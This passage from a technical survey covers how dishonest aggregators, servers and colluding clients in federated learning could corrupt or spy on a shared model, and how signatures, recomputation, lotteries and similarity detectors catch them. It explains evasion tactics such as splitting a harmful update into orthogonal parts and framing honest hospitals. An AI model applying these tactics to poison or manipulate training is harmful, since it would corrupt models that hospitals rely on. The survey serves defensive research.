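The servers then compare hashes of their new models. B's and C's hashes match, so a majority vote would wrongly blame A. Clover avoids this by stopping the round without blaming anyone. If B had signed its message, A could prove that B sent −44, but C's copy of the share is −45. An outsider would need the clients' original signed shares to tell which value is correct.

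Clover also adds random noise to the total so that the model reveals little about any one client. A dishonest server could ruin the model by adding far too much. To check server A's noise, server B adds noise of its own, and server C tests whether the sum follows the expected distribution. Xu and colleagues explain that the test may fail because A or B chose bad noise or because C manipulated the test, so a failure doesn't show which server was dishonest.

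The servers may also all be innocent. Xu and colleagues set the test's significance level at 5 per cent, so honestly generated noise fails about one time in 20. Each server's noise needs its own test, so 200 rounds would produce about 30 false alarms. A single failure is very weak evidence of misconduct, and the servers would do better to repeat the test before abandoning the round.

A third check detects tampering with the clients' data while the servers rearrange it. Each client sends a check value with its update, and the servers test all the check values as one batch. A failed test does not show which client's data was changed. A client could also cause the failure by sending a false check value, but Clover's design does not cover dishonest clients.

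With these safeguards, the servers used about 2.67 times as much communication with each other and up to 3.67 times as much running time as in a version without them.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

When two parties disagree about a calculation, an outsider can settle the dispute by repeating it, and usually a small part is enough. Suppose eight hospitals send updates of 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, and the aggregator publishes a total of 34 instead of 31. One hospital has repeated the addition and challenges the result. Both sides sign their running totals, and a referee looks for the first step where the totals differ.

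| After step | Update added | Challenger's total | Aggregator's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 14 | 14 |
| 6 | 9 | 23 | 26 |
| 7 | 2 | 25 | 28 |
| 8 | 6 | 31 | 34 |

The referee needs only three totals from each side to find the disputed step. It first asks for the totals after step 4. Both sides report 9, so the error is in steps 5 to 8. Their totals after step 6 differ, which narrows the error to step 5 or 6. They agree on 14 after step 5, so the error is in step 6. The referee adds the sixth hospital's signed update, 9, to 14 and gets 23, so the aggregator's signed total of 26 is wrong.

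Each question halves the number of steps in doubt, so eight steps take three questions and a million steps take 20. With a real model, each running total is a long list of numbers, and the two sides can exchange hashes of these lists until they reach the disputed step.

The outcome is transferable evidence, because anyone can check the two signatures on the agreed total, the signed update and the false total, and then repeat one addition. The method also protects an honest aggregator, because a hospital that makes a false challenge ends up defending a wrong step of its own. If the referee's answer matches neither side's, both sides are wrong.

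Under this method, a false result stands unless at least one honest party repeats the aggregation and objects. The ten hospitals could share the work, but if each checked a random tenth of the rounds, about 35 per cent of the rounds would go unchecked. A rota would cover every round with the same total effort, though the aggregator must not know in advance whose turn it is.

They also need a time limit for challenges. If the limit is one day and a round takes an hour, a successful challenge may force them to discard 24 rounds. A shorter limit reduces that loss but gives the challenger less time to obtain the data and repeat the calculation.

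### Available data and reproducible arithmetic

A challenger needs the inputs to repeat a calculation, but hospitals may not want to show one another their updates. If they use secure aggregation, the challenger can add the signed masked messages without seeing any update. Rules more complicated than addition, such as the median, do not work on masked messages.

The inputs must also be complete and genuine. *RollupFL* (Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) separates the record of a round from the aggregation rule, so the same record works with averaging, the median or Krum. In the simpler version, the aggregator logs each update with its hash, and clients must trust it not to rewrite the log. In the other version, clients sign their updates and the system records them on a blockchain. An auditor examines the record after training, so RollupFL does not stop a bad round as it happens.

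Chowdhury and colleagues designed the record to identify malicious clients, not to catch the aggregator. They tested it over 20 rounds on handwritten digits. With 30 per cent malicious clients, the blockchain version scored 0.95 for attributing attacks and 0.92 for detecting altered records, while the simple log scored 0.65 and 0.58. The higher attribution score is hard to explain by the blockchain alone, because a signature proves who sent an update but doesn't make a harmful update easier to recognise. Writing to the blockchain also delayed each round more than simple logging did.

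The signed updates in such a record are what the referee needs to settle a dispute about the aggregator, but the two sides must also get identical results from identical inputs. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, the result rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total rounds to 1,001. Two honest parties that add the same numbers in different orders would therefore disagree, and the referee could wrongly convict one of them.

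Parties that compare hashes cannot allow for a small tolerance, because even the smallest difference in their results produces a completely different hash. The consortium can instead convert updates to whole numbers, as for the residual test, or prescribe the exact order and rounding of every operation.

The hospitals could in principle apply halving to a client's training. Finding the disputed step in a run of 1,000 would take ten questions, and the referee would see only the scans used in that step. But the challenger would need all of the client's data to repeat the run, and a client that trained correctly on false labels would still pass. The method therefore works much better for checking the aggregator than for checking clients.

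### Cost, evidence and trust

| Method | Evidence of a failure | Whom it names | Whom or what one must trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single enclave | A signed hash of the wrong program | The host, but not if it withholds or repeats inputs | The manufacturer, and the host's handling of messages | 1,210 seconds of training in the test by Wu and colleagues |
| DIST-FL | Missing confirmations | Nobody | The manufacturer and a majority of the hosts | 2,350 seconds in the same test |
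| Zhou's two servers | A model that does not match the check value | Nobody | Clients that follow the protocol, and servers that do not collude | 18 milliseconds per client for 20,000 parameters |
| PRoVEFL | A public code that does not match the commitments | Nobody; a server or a client may be at fault | At least one server | About 1.5 seconds per server for 100 clients, 100,000 parameters and a simple limit |
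| Clover | Different hashes or a failed test | Nobody | At least two of the three servers, and the clients | Up to 3.67 times the servers' running time without the safeguards |
| Recomputation with halving | Signed totals and one step that anyone can repeat | Whoever signed the wrong total | At least one honest challenger and a complete record | One repeat of the aggregation per challenger, plus 20 questions for a million steps |

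The overheads come from different models and machines, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. For ten hospitals that already keep signed round records, recomputation is probably the easiest method to add, since averaging ten updates takes far less work than training the model. They can combine it with an enclave, which hides the updates from the host, but only if the enclave also signs the list of inputs it used, because a challenger would otherwise have nothing to recompute.

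## Dropped clients, invented clients and forked models

A dishonest aggregator can influence the inputs before it adds them, and a referee who repeats the aggregation starts from those same inputs. The aggregator can leave out honest clients, add clients it runs itself, or send clients different models so that honest training produces different updates. In each case the sum is correct, so recomputing it reveals no discrepancy and a proof of correct addition is valid.

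### Leaving out honest updates

Suppose five hospitals send the honest updates 1, 1, 4, 6 and 8, which vary because the hospitals have different patients.

| Updates the aggregator includes | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 4, 6, 8 | 20 | 4 |
| 4, 6, 8 | 18 | 6 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 6 | 2 |

The aggregator can raise the average to 6 or lower it to 2 by leaving out two hospitals, without altering an update or forging a signature.

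Leaving clients out gives the aggregator less power than overwriting the model. A plain average lies between the smallest and largest updates in it, so omitting some can't plant a backdoor that none of the updates contains. Omission can erase what some hospitals taught the model, as in the DIST-FL test where a host withheld updates from clients with pictures of trucks. It can also strengthen an existing attack, because if the aggregator leaves out five of ten hospitals, the weight of a remaining poisoned update rises from a tenth to a fifth.

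Secure aggregation limits how many clients the aggregator can leave out. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lotto*, a system for selecting clients, that the aggregator learns nothing useful if too few clients remain to help it remove the masks. If ten hospitals set the minimum at seven and check that they all have the same list of participants, the aggregator can leave out at most three. A minimum of nine allows only one omission, but honest dropouts would make more rounds fail. If each hospital independently loses its connection in 5 per cent of rounds, about 9 per cent of rounds would fail with a minimum of nine, compared with 0.1 per cent with a minimum of seven.

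A closed input set, as in the protocol by Lesaignoux and colleagues, exposes the omission of any submission that reached the board in time. But the set covers only clients that submitted something, so it does not show whether the aggregator invited hospital 3 to the round, or whether it sent the model too late for the hospital to finish training.

### What a proof of participation shows

FedPoP, the November 2025 scheme by İşler and colleagues, lets clients prove that they took part. At the end of a round, the clients that the aggregator counts as online receive the new model, and each signs it with its share of a common signing key. If enough clients sign, the aggregator can combine their partial signatures into one that does not reveal who signed. The aggregator also gives these clients a secret group key. To prove its participation later, a client presents the combined signature and shows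 that it holds the group key without revealing the key.

İşler and colleagues report that this adds 0.97 seconds per round with 100 clients and a minimum of 90 signatures. In their detailed timings, however, secure aggregation itself takes 0.97 seconds, and making and combining the signatures takes about 0.4 seconds.

The combined signature shows that at least 90 clients signed the model, but not that the model includes their updates, because a client cannot see whether a hidden sum includes its own update. The scheme relies on the aggregator to include the updates, and lets it set the deadline and decide who was online. All participants use the same signature and group key. The aggregator has both and could pass them to a client that did nothing.

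A hospital without a proof cannot show that the aggregator dropped it. Its connection may have failed, or it may never have received an invitation.

The record therefore has to include a signed list of invited clients, which the aggregator posts at the start of each round, before training begins. If the ten hospitals have agreed that everyone takes part in every round, the aggregator breaks the rules by posting a list without hospital 3. If the aggregator is supposed to select 10 of 100 clients at random, a client's missing invitation is evidence of misconduct only when it is part of a long series. The chance that a particular client gets no invitation in 200 rounds is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion.

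To prove that the aggregator dropped an invited client, an outsider needs the signed invitation, proof of delivery and the closed list of inputs. The hospital should keep the first two, and the board should keep the list.

An honest aggregator can still look guilty if it loses its connection to the board just before the deadline and closes the list without the last entries. The rules should require the aggregator to read the board again before publishing the list, and to cancel the round if it can't.

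Network failures can also look like deliberate targeting. Suppose an outage cuts off three rural hospitals whose patients are older than average. The model then learns less about older patients, as it would if the aggregator had left those hospitals out on purpose. Rajabi and Toorani distinguish between clients that sent a message and clients whose message arrived in time, but only the aggregator sees what arrived. If the hospitals' submissions are also missing from the board, a network failure is the more likely explanation.

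### Clients that the aggregator runs itself

An aggregator that controls enrolment can also invent clients. In history B of the four-client example, every client sent 1 and the aggregator published 2, and recomputing the average exposed this. Suppose the aggregator instead enrols a fifth client, keeps that client's signing key and signs an update of 6. The correct average is now (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 6) / 5 = 2, so the residual is zero and client 5 appears responsible in the record. If the other clients expel client 5, the aggregator can enrol a sixth client and repeat the attack.

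These false clients are Sybils, like those an outside attacker might run, but here the party that admits new members created them.

An aggregator that controls selection has an advantage even if it cannot enrol any clients. It can fill four of ten places with only four malicious clients, whereas Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker who depends on random selection would need 71 out of 100.

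### A lottery that clients can check

Lotto lets clients check that each round's participants were chosen at random. Jiang and colleagues designed it to protect privacy, because an aggregator that fills a round with its own clients can defeat secure aggregation. Random selection also limits how many poisoners the aggregator can include.

It uses a verifiable random function. A client enters the round number and its secret key and gets an unpredictable number, along with a proof that others can check using the client's public key. Each key gives only one valid number per round, so a client can't draw again. To select 100 of 10,000 clients, Lotto works as follows:

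1. The aggregator announces the round number and the size of the population.
2. Each client draws a number between 0 and 1 and volunteers if it is below 0.013. On average, 130 clients volunteer, which makes it unlikely that there will be fewer than 100.
3. The aggregator should choose 100 volunteers at random. It sends them the list of participants with everyone's numbers and proofs.
4. Each participant checks the proofs and makes sure that the list has 100 members, that it is one of them, and that the round number is new.
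5. Each participant signs the list. The aggregator passes on the signatures, and the participants stop if the lists differ or a signature is missing.

The aggregator can still cheat when it cuts the 130 volunteers to 100, by discarding only honest ones. If 1 per cent of the population is dishonest, about 1.3 of the volunteers will be dishonest on average, so dishonest clients will make up 1.3 per cent of the participants. The aggregator could gain more by announcing a population of only 1,000, which would raise the limit to 0.13 and produce about ten times as many volunteers. Clients therefore refuse to take part if the announced population is below an agreed minimum.

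Jiang and colleagues give an example with 200,000 clients, 1,000 of them dishonest, and 200 places per round. Without protection, a malicious aggregator can always fill more than 5 per cent of the places with dishonest clients. With Lotto, the probability that it can do this is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, or roughly one in eight million. In tests with up to 700 clients, Lotto lengthened rounds by at most about 10 per cent.

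The listed checks require only that the round number be new. An aggregator that knows its own clients' keys could try many unused numbers and announce one that favours them. Numbering the rounds in sequence would prevent this.

A discarded volunteer also can't tell whether it lost a fair draw. The consortium could replace the draw with a fixed rule, such as keeping the 100 lowest numbers. A discarded client with a lower number than someone on the list could then prove that the list was wrong, provided it could also prove that it volunteered in time. In DIST-FL, from 2026, the aggregator's host can't choose who is on the list, because a random number in a shared ledger determines the whole list.

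Some federations do not want a purely random selection. Oort, a method that Jiang and colleagues use for comparison, favours clients that respond quickly and have data the model still handles badly. An honest aggregator that uses it may repeatedly pass over the same slow hospitals, which can look like targeted omission. Lotto approximates such methods by letting the aggregator exclude the least useful clients before the lottery. A dishonest aggregator could exclude only honest clients, so the clients need to limit how many it can exclude. If 5 per cent of clients are dishonest and the aggregator excludes 75 per cent of the population, the dishonest share of the remaining clients can rise to 20 per cent.

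The list that participants sign prevents the aggregator from later claiming that someone else took part in the lottery round. But Lotto does not require the aggregator to sign the list it sends. If two participants sign different lists, the aggregator may have sent two versions, or one participant may be lying. The aggregator's signature on each copy would show which happened. A missing message can also stop the round, and the participants cannot tell whether the network lost it or the aggregator withheld it.

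### Who issues the identities

Selecting participants by a fair lottery does not help if most of the clients are fake. If the aggregator runs 6,000 of the 10,000 identities, about 60 of every 100 participants will be its own, and all the checks will still pass.

Jiang and colleagues therefore rely on a separate authority to register clients and publish their keys. Clients contact it directly, not through the aggregator. The authority also generates the lottery keys, so a client can't keep trying keys until it finds one that wins a particular round. Registration must be difficult enough to stop one party from collecting thousands of identities. Jiang and colleagues cite Hong Kong Post as an example, which requires a personal identity document for an individual certificate. If the aggregator controls the authority, it can invent as many clients as it likes.

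Ten hospitals can all take part in every round, so they don't need a lottery to choose participants. They still need a membership list that the aggregator can't extend on its own. For example, existing members could check that a new hospital exists and then countersign its key.

To prove that client 5 is fake, an investigator needs the enrolment file and confirmation that the organisation named in it does not exist or never joined. The registration authority must keep this file. Proving that the aggregator invented client 5 also requires a link between the two, such as client 5's secret key on the aggregator's computers. The aggregator's signature on the enrolment is not enough, because an outsider may have deceived the aggregator with forged papers.

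Network failures can also create apparent Sybils. If hospital 3 loses its connection during enrolment and tries again with a new key, it may appear on the list twice. An honest aggregator that approved both entries will look as if it had invented a client. The authority can resolve this by asking hospital 3 to confirm that both entries are its own and cancel one.

### Different models in the same round

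An aggregator that forks the model can manipulate the inputs without changing the list of clients, because each update depends on the model the client starts from.

Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that an aggregator can read hidden updates by sending clients different models. Suppose the aggregator sends hospital 1 the genuine model and sends the other nine hospitals a model whose parameters prevent it from learning. The nine train honestly but produce updates of zero, so the sum of all ten updates is hospital 1's update. Secure aggregation still works as designed, and the attack would succeed with any number of clients.

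An update of zero is easy to notice, so Pasquini and colleagues also tested a subtler attack. The aggregator alters the target's model so that two chosen parameters change only if the training data includes a particular image, and it keeps those parameters fixed in everyone else's model. The sum of the updates then reveals whether the target has the image. In tests on three image datasets, the attack was right about 99 per cent of the time with training batches of up to 128 images.

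Forking can also corrupt a model. In the five-hospital example, if the aggregator had given the two hospitals that sent 1 a model that produced updates of 0, the average would have been 18 / 5 = 3.6 instead of 4. Both hospitals would still be on the list and would have signed their updates, so the aggregator would have removed their contributions without dropping them. The aggregator could also send a backdoored model to just one hospital.

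### How clients discover a fork

If the aggregator signs two different models for the same round, the signed copies are transferable evidence against it. Each hospital sees only its own copy, so the hospitals must compare what they received to discover the difference.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest that each client sign a hash of its model and send it to the others through the aggregator. The aggregator can't alter a signed hash unnoticed, and the clients stop if the hashes differ. This works only if the clients have one another's genuine public keys. The exchange adds a round of messages, though clients can sometimes combine it with the setup for secure aggregation.

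A client's signature shows only which model the client claims to have received. If hospital 5 reports a different hash, it may be lying to incriminate the aggregator. An honest hospital can prove its claim by producing the aggregator's signed message, so hospitals should refuse to train on an unsigned model.

*RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025) uses intermediate servers to help clients detect a fork. The servers receive a message authentication code for each client's copy of the model, and the method works if at least one intermediate server and two clients are honest. But anyone with the secret key can produce such a code, so a mismatch warns the clients but does not prove to a court what the aggregator sent.

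A shared log simplifies the comparison. The aggregator posts the model's signed hash before sending the model out, and each hospital checks its copy against the entry. Ten hospitals then need 10 checks instead of 45 pairwise comparisons. The log's operator could show different entries to different hospitals, so the hospitals should sometimes compare the latest entry by telephone or another channel that neither the operator nor the aggregator controls.

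None of these comparisons reveals a harmful model that the aggregator sends to everyone. But a single signed copy may be enough to detect the crude attack, because an investigator can train that copy on other data and see that it never learns.

### Masks that depend on the model

Pasquini and colleagues propose another remedy, which makes a forked round useless to the aggregator. In each pair of clients, each client calculates its mask from the pair's shared secret and the model it received, so the masks cancel only if both clients have the same model.

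Suppose clients 1 and 2 each have an update of 1. If they have the same model, both calculate the mask 37. Client 1 sends 1 + 37 = 38 and client 2 sends 1 − 37 = −36, which add up to the correct sum, 2. If client 2 has a different model, it might calculate the mask 52 and send 1 − 52 = −51. The total is then −13, and the aggregator can't work out the correct sum. Calculating the masks from the model requires no extra round of messages.

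The remedy protects the updates but does not produce evidence against the aggregator. A dishonest aggregator that receives a meaningless total can report that the round failed. A damaged download or a client that deliberately used the wrong mask would also produce a meaningless total, so the hospitals still need the aggregator's signed models to identify it as the cause.

Each hospital should keep the aggregator's signed message, and also the model if it wants to show what the fork did. A damaged download won't incriminate an honest aggregator, because its signature won't match the damaged file.

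However, a restart might incriminate an honest aggregator. Suppose the aggregator sends four hospitals the model for round 12, then loses its connection and restarts from a backup. If it sends the other six a slightly different model, it has signed two models for the same round without meaning to deceive anyone. It can avoid incriminating itself by numbering each attempt and posting a signed cancellation before it starts again. Two signed models with the same attempt number would then show that it broke the rules, though not that it did so on purpose.

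Comparing hashes is harder in asynchronous training, where clients work at their own pace and start from different versions of the model. Pasquini and colleagues call efficient protection against forks in this setting an open problem. Signed version numbers would help, because two copies of the same version should still be identical. But the aggregator would also have to post every version on the common log, because otherwise it could give each client a version that no other client receives.

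## Collusion among clients and with the aggregator

The comparisons that expose dropped clients and forked models depend on clients reporting honestly. A client colluding with the aggregator can fail to report a missing entry or confirm a hash it never received. Clients can also collude against an honest aggregator, and in a federation with more than one server, the servers may collude with one another.

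Researchers use "collusion" in two senses. In most work on secure aggregation, it means that parties pool what they know to read somebody else's update. In the earlier example with masks, client 1 sent 56, its update plus the masks 20 and 35. If clients 2 and 3 tell the aggregator these masks, it can subtract them and learn that client 1's update was 1. In the second sense, parties work together to corrupt the model, and a protocol that keeps updates private may do nothing to stop that.

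The security goals of Zhou's two-server scheme include collusion resistance, which Zhou defines as protecting the other clients' data when some clients help one of the servers. Zhou excludes collusion aimed at forging the model and notes that related work does the same. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* counts collusion among the threats that researchers have repeatedly neglected.

| Who colludes | To learn private data | To corrupt the model |
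|---|---|---|
| Several clients | They subtract their own updates from the published sum to learn more about the rest | They divide a harmful change among themselves or send many copies of it |
| Clients and the aggregator | The clients reveal the masks they share with an honest client | The aggregator skips a check or leaks honest updates; a client leaks a secret key |
| Several servers | They combine their shares and read every update | They agree on a false result |

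### Looking for clients that are too similar

Clients that pursue the same goal may send similar updates. FoolsGold, a defence from 2018, uses this to find Sybils. It adds up each client's updates over past rounds, compares the directions of the totals, and gives less weight to clients whose totals are unusually similar. FoolsGold doesn't need an honest majority, but it assumes that honest clients send less similar updates than Sybils do because their data differ.

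In *Securing Federated Learning against Overwhelming Collusive Attackers*, Ranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2022) tested FoolsGold with 50 clients, 70 per cent of them attackers who swapped two labels in their data. FoolsGold did worse than plain averaging because it mistakenly removed honest clients, which strengthened the attack.

Ranjan and colleagues propose two detectors, both based on the correlation between clients' updates. One links all the clients in a tree, always adding the strongest remaining link that doesn't form a loop. It then cuts the weakest link, which splits the clients into two groups, and flags the group with the higher average correlation.

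Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between two colluders, 0.5 between any two of three honest clients, and 0.1 between a colluder and an honest client. The tree contains one link of 0.9, two of 0.5 and one of 0.1. Cutting the 0.1 link separates the colluders from the honest clients, and the method flags the colluding pair. Ranjan and colleagues report that their detectors cancel the attackers' influence even when attackers make up 70 per cent of the clients.

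They prove that the tree method finds exactly the colluders if every pair of colluders is more alike than every honest pair, and every honest pair is more alike than every mixed pair. This order did not hold for every pair in their measurements. Colluders can also break it on purpose. If the two colluders in the example add enough random variation to lower their correlation to 0.4, the same steps flag the three honest clients. The method also flags a group when nobody is colluding, because it assumes at least two attackers.

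### How FedCut finds groups of colluders

Some detectors sort the clients into two groups and treat the smaller one as malicious. Colluders can defeat this by forming several groups that send different harmful updates. *FedCut* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that first works out how many groups there are.

FedCut treats each update as a point in a network and gives each pair of updates a similarity between 0 and 1:

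A_ij = exp(−‖g_i − g_j‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖g_i − g_j‖ is the distance between the two updates, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The network includes updates from several rounds, so colluders who keep sending similar updates stand out more.

The method then divides the network where the connections are weakest. For each possible division, it adds up the similarities that cross the line and compares them with the total similarity of each group's members to everyone. This is the normalised cut:

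cost = crossing similarity / total for group 1 + crossing similarity / total for group 2

Suppose three honest clients each send an update of 1, two colluders each send 4, and σ is 1. Equal updates have a similarity of 1, while updates of 1 and 4 have a similarity of about 0.011. Separating the colluders from the honest clients gives a cut value of about 0.02, while separating one honest client from the rest gives about 0.87. FedCut chooses the division with the lower value. Dividing by the group totals makes FedCut less likely to cut off a single client just because few links connect it to the others.

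To find the number of groups, FedCut rescales the table of similarities and calculates its eigenvalues. If the clients fall into c clearly separate groups, c eigenvalues are close to 1 and the next one is noticeably smaller. FedCut therefore finds the largest drop between consecutive eigenvalues, called the eigengap, and counts the eigenvalues before it. It also uses the eigenvalues to choose σ.

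Gu and colleagues distinguish four types of attack. Their theorem assumes that all honest updates lie within a certain distance of the honest average and that honest clients outnumber attackers.

| Attack | What the attackers send | Number of groups the theorem predicts |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | Harmful updates far from the honest ones and from each other | One more than the number of attackers |
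| Open collusion | One or more tight groups of harmful updates, far from the honest ones | One more than the number of colluding groups |
| Mimicry | Almost identical updates within the honest range | More than half the number of clients |
| Mixture | Any combination | The theorem gives no number |

With 100 clients, 30 attackers who act separately produce 31 groups, and 30 colluders in three tight groups produce four. Mimicry produces more than 50, because a scale fine enough to separate the colluders from honest clients also separates honest clients from one another. FedCut recognises mimicry by this larger number of groups.

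In tests on photographs of clothing, FedCut lost less than 3 per cent of the model's performance under each of eight attacks. Each of the six other methods tested lost more than 10 per cent under at least one attack. Across all the experiments, FedCut performed 2.1 to 16.5 per cent better than existing methods on average, and 17.6 to 69.5 per cent better in the worst cases.

These figures measure the quality of the model, not how often FedCut accused the right clients. All eight attacks aimed to degrade the model, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors. When hospitals treat different kinds of patients, honest updates vary more, which makes mimics harder to detect.

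Gu and colleagues assume that attackers can see every client's updates and that the server is honest. In practice, attackers would most easily get those updates by colluding with the server, which also runs the detector.

### What similar updates can prove

Two honest hospitals may send very similar updates because they belong to the same chain, use the same scanner or treat the same kinds of patients. If both hire the same company to label their scans, they will also share its mistakes. The company may even be the poisoner, without either hospital knowing.

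Similar updates are evidence of a common cause, which may be coordination. They do not show that anyone intended harm or that one party controls the clients. An investigator who suspects Sybils needs other evidence, such as enrolment records, payments or the same signing key on two computers.

Colluders can also avoid sending similar updates. Suppose two clients want to add the harmful change (4, 4) to the sum. One can contribute (4, 0) and the other (0, 4). These changes are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, but they still add up to (4, 4). With 20 colluders, each share could be small enough to be indistinguishable from the natural differences between honest clients. A high similarity score can justify a closer look or a short quarantine, but a low score does not rule out collusion.

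### When the aggregator skips a check

Collusion with the aggregator weakens some kinds of evidence more than others. A client's signature still ties the client to its update, and anyone with the inputs can still recompute the result. But the aggregator may put a false time on a receipt it signs for a colluding client, and it may skip checks that only it performs.

The filter that Lesaignoux and colleagues designed in 2026 requires clients to scale their updates to length 1 before it compares them with the reference. In the basic protocol, however, only the aggregator checks the scaling.

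Suppose the reference is fixed at (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.9. The proof then has to show that the inner product is not negative and that its square is at least 0.9² = 0.81. A malicious client's update has a true cosine similarity of 0.5, so the filter should reject it.

| Update the client commits to | Length | True similarity | Inner product | Its square | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
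| (0.5, 0.866) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Reject |
| (1, 1.732) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Keep |

Both updates point in the same direction. The client only has to skip the scaling and the aggregator to ignore the omission. The aggregator can then produce valid proofs for the inner product, the decision and the average, because each proof correctly describes the committed numbers.

In the real protocol, the reference is the sum of the scaled updates, so an oversized update can do more damage. Suppose three honest clients commit to (1, 0) and the colluder commits to (0, 10). The reference becomes (3, 10), whose squared length is 109, and an update now needs a squared inner product of at least 0.81 × 109, or about 88. The squared inner product is 3² = 9 for each honest client and 100² = 10,000 for the colluder. The filter therefore rejects all three honest clients, leaving only the colluder's update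 to build the next model from.

The extension by Lesaignoux and colleagues closes this gap by having each client prove that its scaled update has the right length. Anyone can check the proof, so the aggregator can no longer waive the requirement.

The proof has to allow a small error because clients round their parameters to whole numbers. Rounding moves each parameter by at most one half, which changes the length of an update with d parameters by at most √d/2. If clients scale their updates to a length of 65,536 and the model has a million parameters, the permitted error is 500, or less than 1 per cent of that length, so a colluder gains almost nothing from it.

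A consortium that used the basic version can still investigate afterwards, because the commitments are on the public board and covered by the client's signature. If an auditor obtains the values that open them, everyone can see the wrong length. This is evidence against both colluders, since the client broke the scaling rule and the aggregator needed the same values to create its proofs, so it cannot claim it had no chance to notice. But only the two colluders have these values. The rules should therefore require clients to open a commitment when an auditor asks, and treat a refusal as a violation.

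The aggregator sees every similarity score, so it can advise a colluding client despite the public proof of length. If the threshold is 0.9 and the client's update scored 0.87, the aggregator can tell the client how much to change the next one. That update then passes every check, and nothing in the record shows where the client got the information.

### One disloyal client and a shared secret key

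Clients who check the aggregator's sum with a shared secret must trust one another not to help the aggregator cheat. Zhou proves that a server has at most a tiny chance of forging a result, about one in 10¹⁸ with the settings in the experiments, but the proof assumes that no client helps a server.

If a client reveals the secret test vector, the computation server can change several parameters so that their effects on the check cancel out, as in the EIFL example. The vector changes every round, but the clients derive all the vectors from a key they receive at the start, so leaking the key exposes every later round as well. A new client receives the key when it joins, so a computation server that can enrol a false client doesn't need to recruit a real one. Since all clients hold the same key, finding a copy on the server would not show who leaked it.

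VerifyNet, the 2019 system for checking the aggregator's sum, has a similar weakness. *Enhanced Security Verifiable Secure Aggregation Scheme in Federated Learning*, a preprint, reports that VerifyNet tolerates little collusion and confirms this with experiments. The proposed repair randomises how the keys for VerifyNet's tags are generated, to stop a malicious server from obtaining shared keys and forging data. It also prevents the server from combining old messages into a forgery. With 500 clients and 5,000 parameters each, the repaired scheme needed about 0.6 per cent more computation and 3.5 per cent more communication than VerifyNet.

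Separate keys limit what one disloyal client can give away. If client 4 in the scheme by Bottoni and colleagues gives its key to the aggregator, the aggregator can authenticate any value in client 4's name but not in client 1's.

This doesn't make the sum safe. Suppose all four clients send 1, and the aggregator holds client 4's key and wants a sum of 8. It authenticates a 5 for client 4, and the check passes. Client 4 could have produced the same sum alone by sending a 5. Bottoni and colleagues consider a curious or malicious aggregator, but not one that holds a client's key.

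Separate keys are more useful when the size of each update is also limited. If every client has to prove that its authenticated value is no more than 3, the colluders can raise the sum only to 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6. This limit doesn't constrain a forger with a shared key, because the false amount isn't part of any client's update. Separate keys also leave better evidence, because an auditor who later opens the updates will find the 5 under client 4's name.

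Guo's repaired version of VeriFL uses a public hash function instead of a shared secret key, and its proof covers clients who help a corrupt aggregator. If N clients take part and at least t must stay until the end, the proof requires the number of corrupt clients to be smaller than both t and 2t − N. With ten hospitals and a minimum of seven, it covers an aggregator with up to three accomplices. Raising the minimum to nine raises that limit to seven, but more rounds will then fail because of lost connections.

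Guo warns that the protocol does not prevent corrupt clients from submitting poisoned updates. When the check fails, the clients learn only that they should stop, not who cheated.

### How colluders can frame an honest party

An honest client may fail a check because of something another client sent it. *No Vandalism* (2024) illustrates this problem and a way to resolve it. In its protocol, clients split their updates into secret shares, encrypt them for one another and send them through the aggregator. Each client later adds up the shares it received and returns the total, which the aggregator compares with published commitments.

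Suppose client 3 should receive the shares 4, 7 and 9, but client 1 sends it a 5 instead of the 4. Client 3 correctly reports a sum of 21, while the commitments require 20, so client 3 looks guilty. The protocol then requires client 3 to prove that at least one of the shares it received was invalid. If it can, suspicion moves to the sender.

The aggregator distributes the clients' public keys in this protocol, so it could also frame a client. It could give client 1 a false key for client 3, decrypt client 1's share, and send client 3 an altered share encrypted with client 3's real key. Client 3's proof would then make client 1 look guilty. The clients can prevent this by checking the list of keys with one another and signing every encrypted share, since an altered share would not have client 1's signature.

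Colluders may also try to open an honest client's commitment to a false value. In the protocol by Lesaignoux and colleagues, an honest aggregator may open a badly scaled commitment to show others the error. The commitment has the form w·G + o·H, where w is the parameter, o is a random number, and G and H are public values. Normally nobody can find another w and o that give the same commitment. But suppose the aggregator chose H and knows that H = 3·G. If a client commits to w = 2 with o = 4, the commitment is 2·G + 12·G = 14·G. The aggregator can then claim that w was 5 and o was 3, because 5·G + 9·G is also 14·G.

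Everyone would then see apparently valid proof that the client had submitted a 5, with the client's genuine signature. To prevent this, the consortium should derive H by applying an agreed hash function to a public text, so that nobody knows how H relates to G.

Colluding clients can frame another client by mimicking its update. If two colluders copy hospital 3's update, a detector that looks for similar clients will place hospital 3 in the suspicious group. The colluders need to see the update first, and a colluding aggregator can show it to them. Sealing updates in commitments prevents copying within the same round, but each commitment must include the sender's name. Otherwise, a colluder could copy hospital 3's commitment without knowing the update inside, wait for hospital 3 to open it, and then open the copy with the same values.

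Colluding clients can also frame an honest aggregator. For example, two hospitals could both claim that it sent them a forked model. Their agreement makes the claim sound more credible but isn't proof, because they could have invented it together. The other hospitals should still insist on a copy of the model signed by the aggregator, however many clients support the accusation.

### Collusion between servers

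Schemes that divide the work between servers usually assume that at least one server, or a majority, is honest. Zhou argues that two servers are unlikely to collude if they belong to different companies or operate in different countries, since contracts and conflicting interests discourage it. This is a reasonable precaution, but clients cannot check it.

If Zhou's two servers collude, they can combine what they know to read every update and derive the test vector. They can then alter the model and still pass the check without any client's help.

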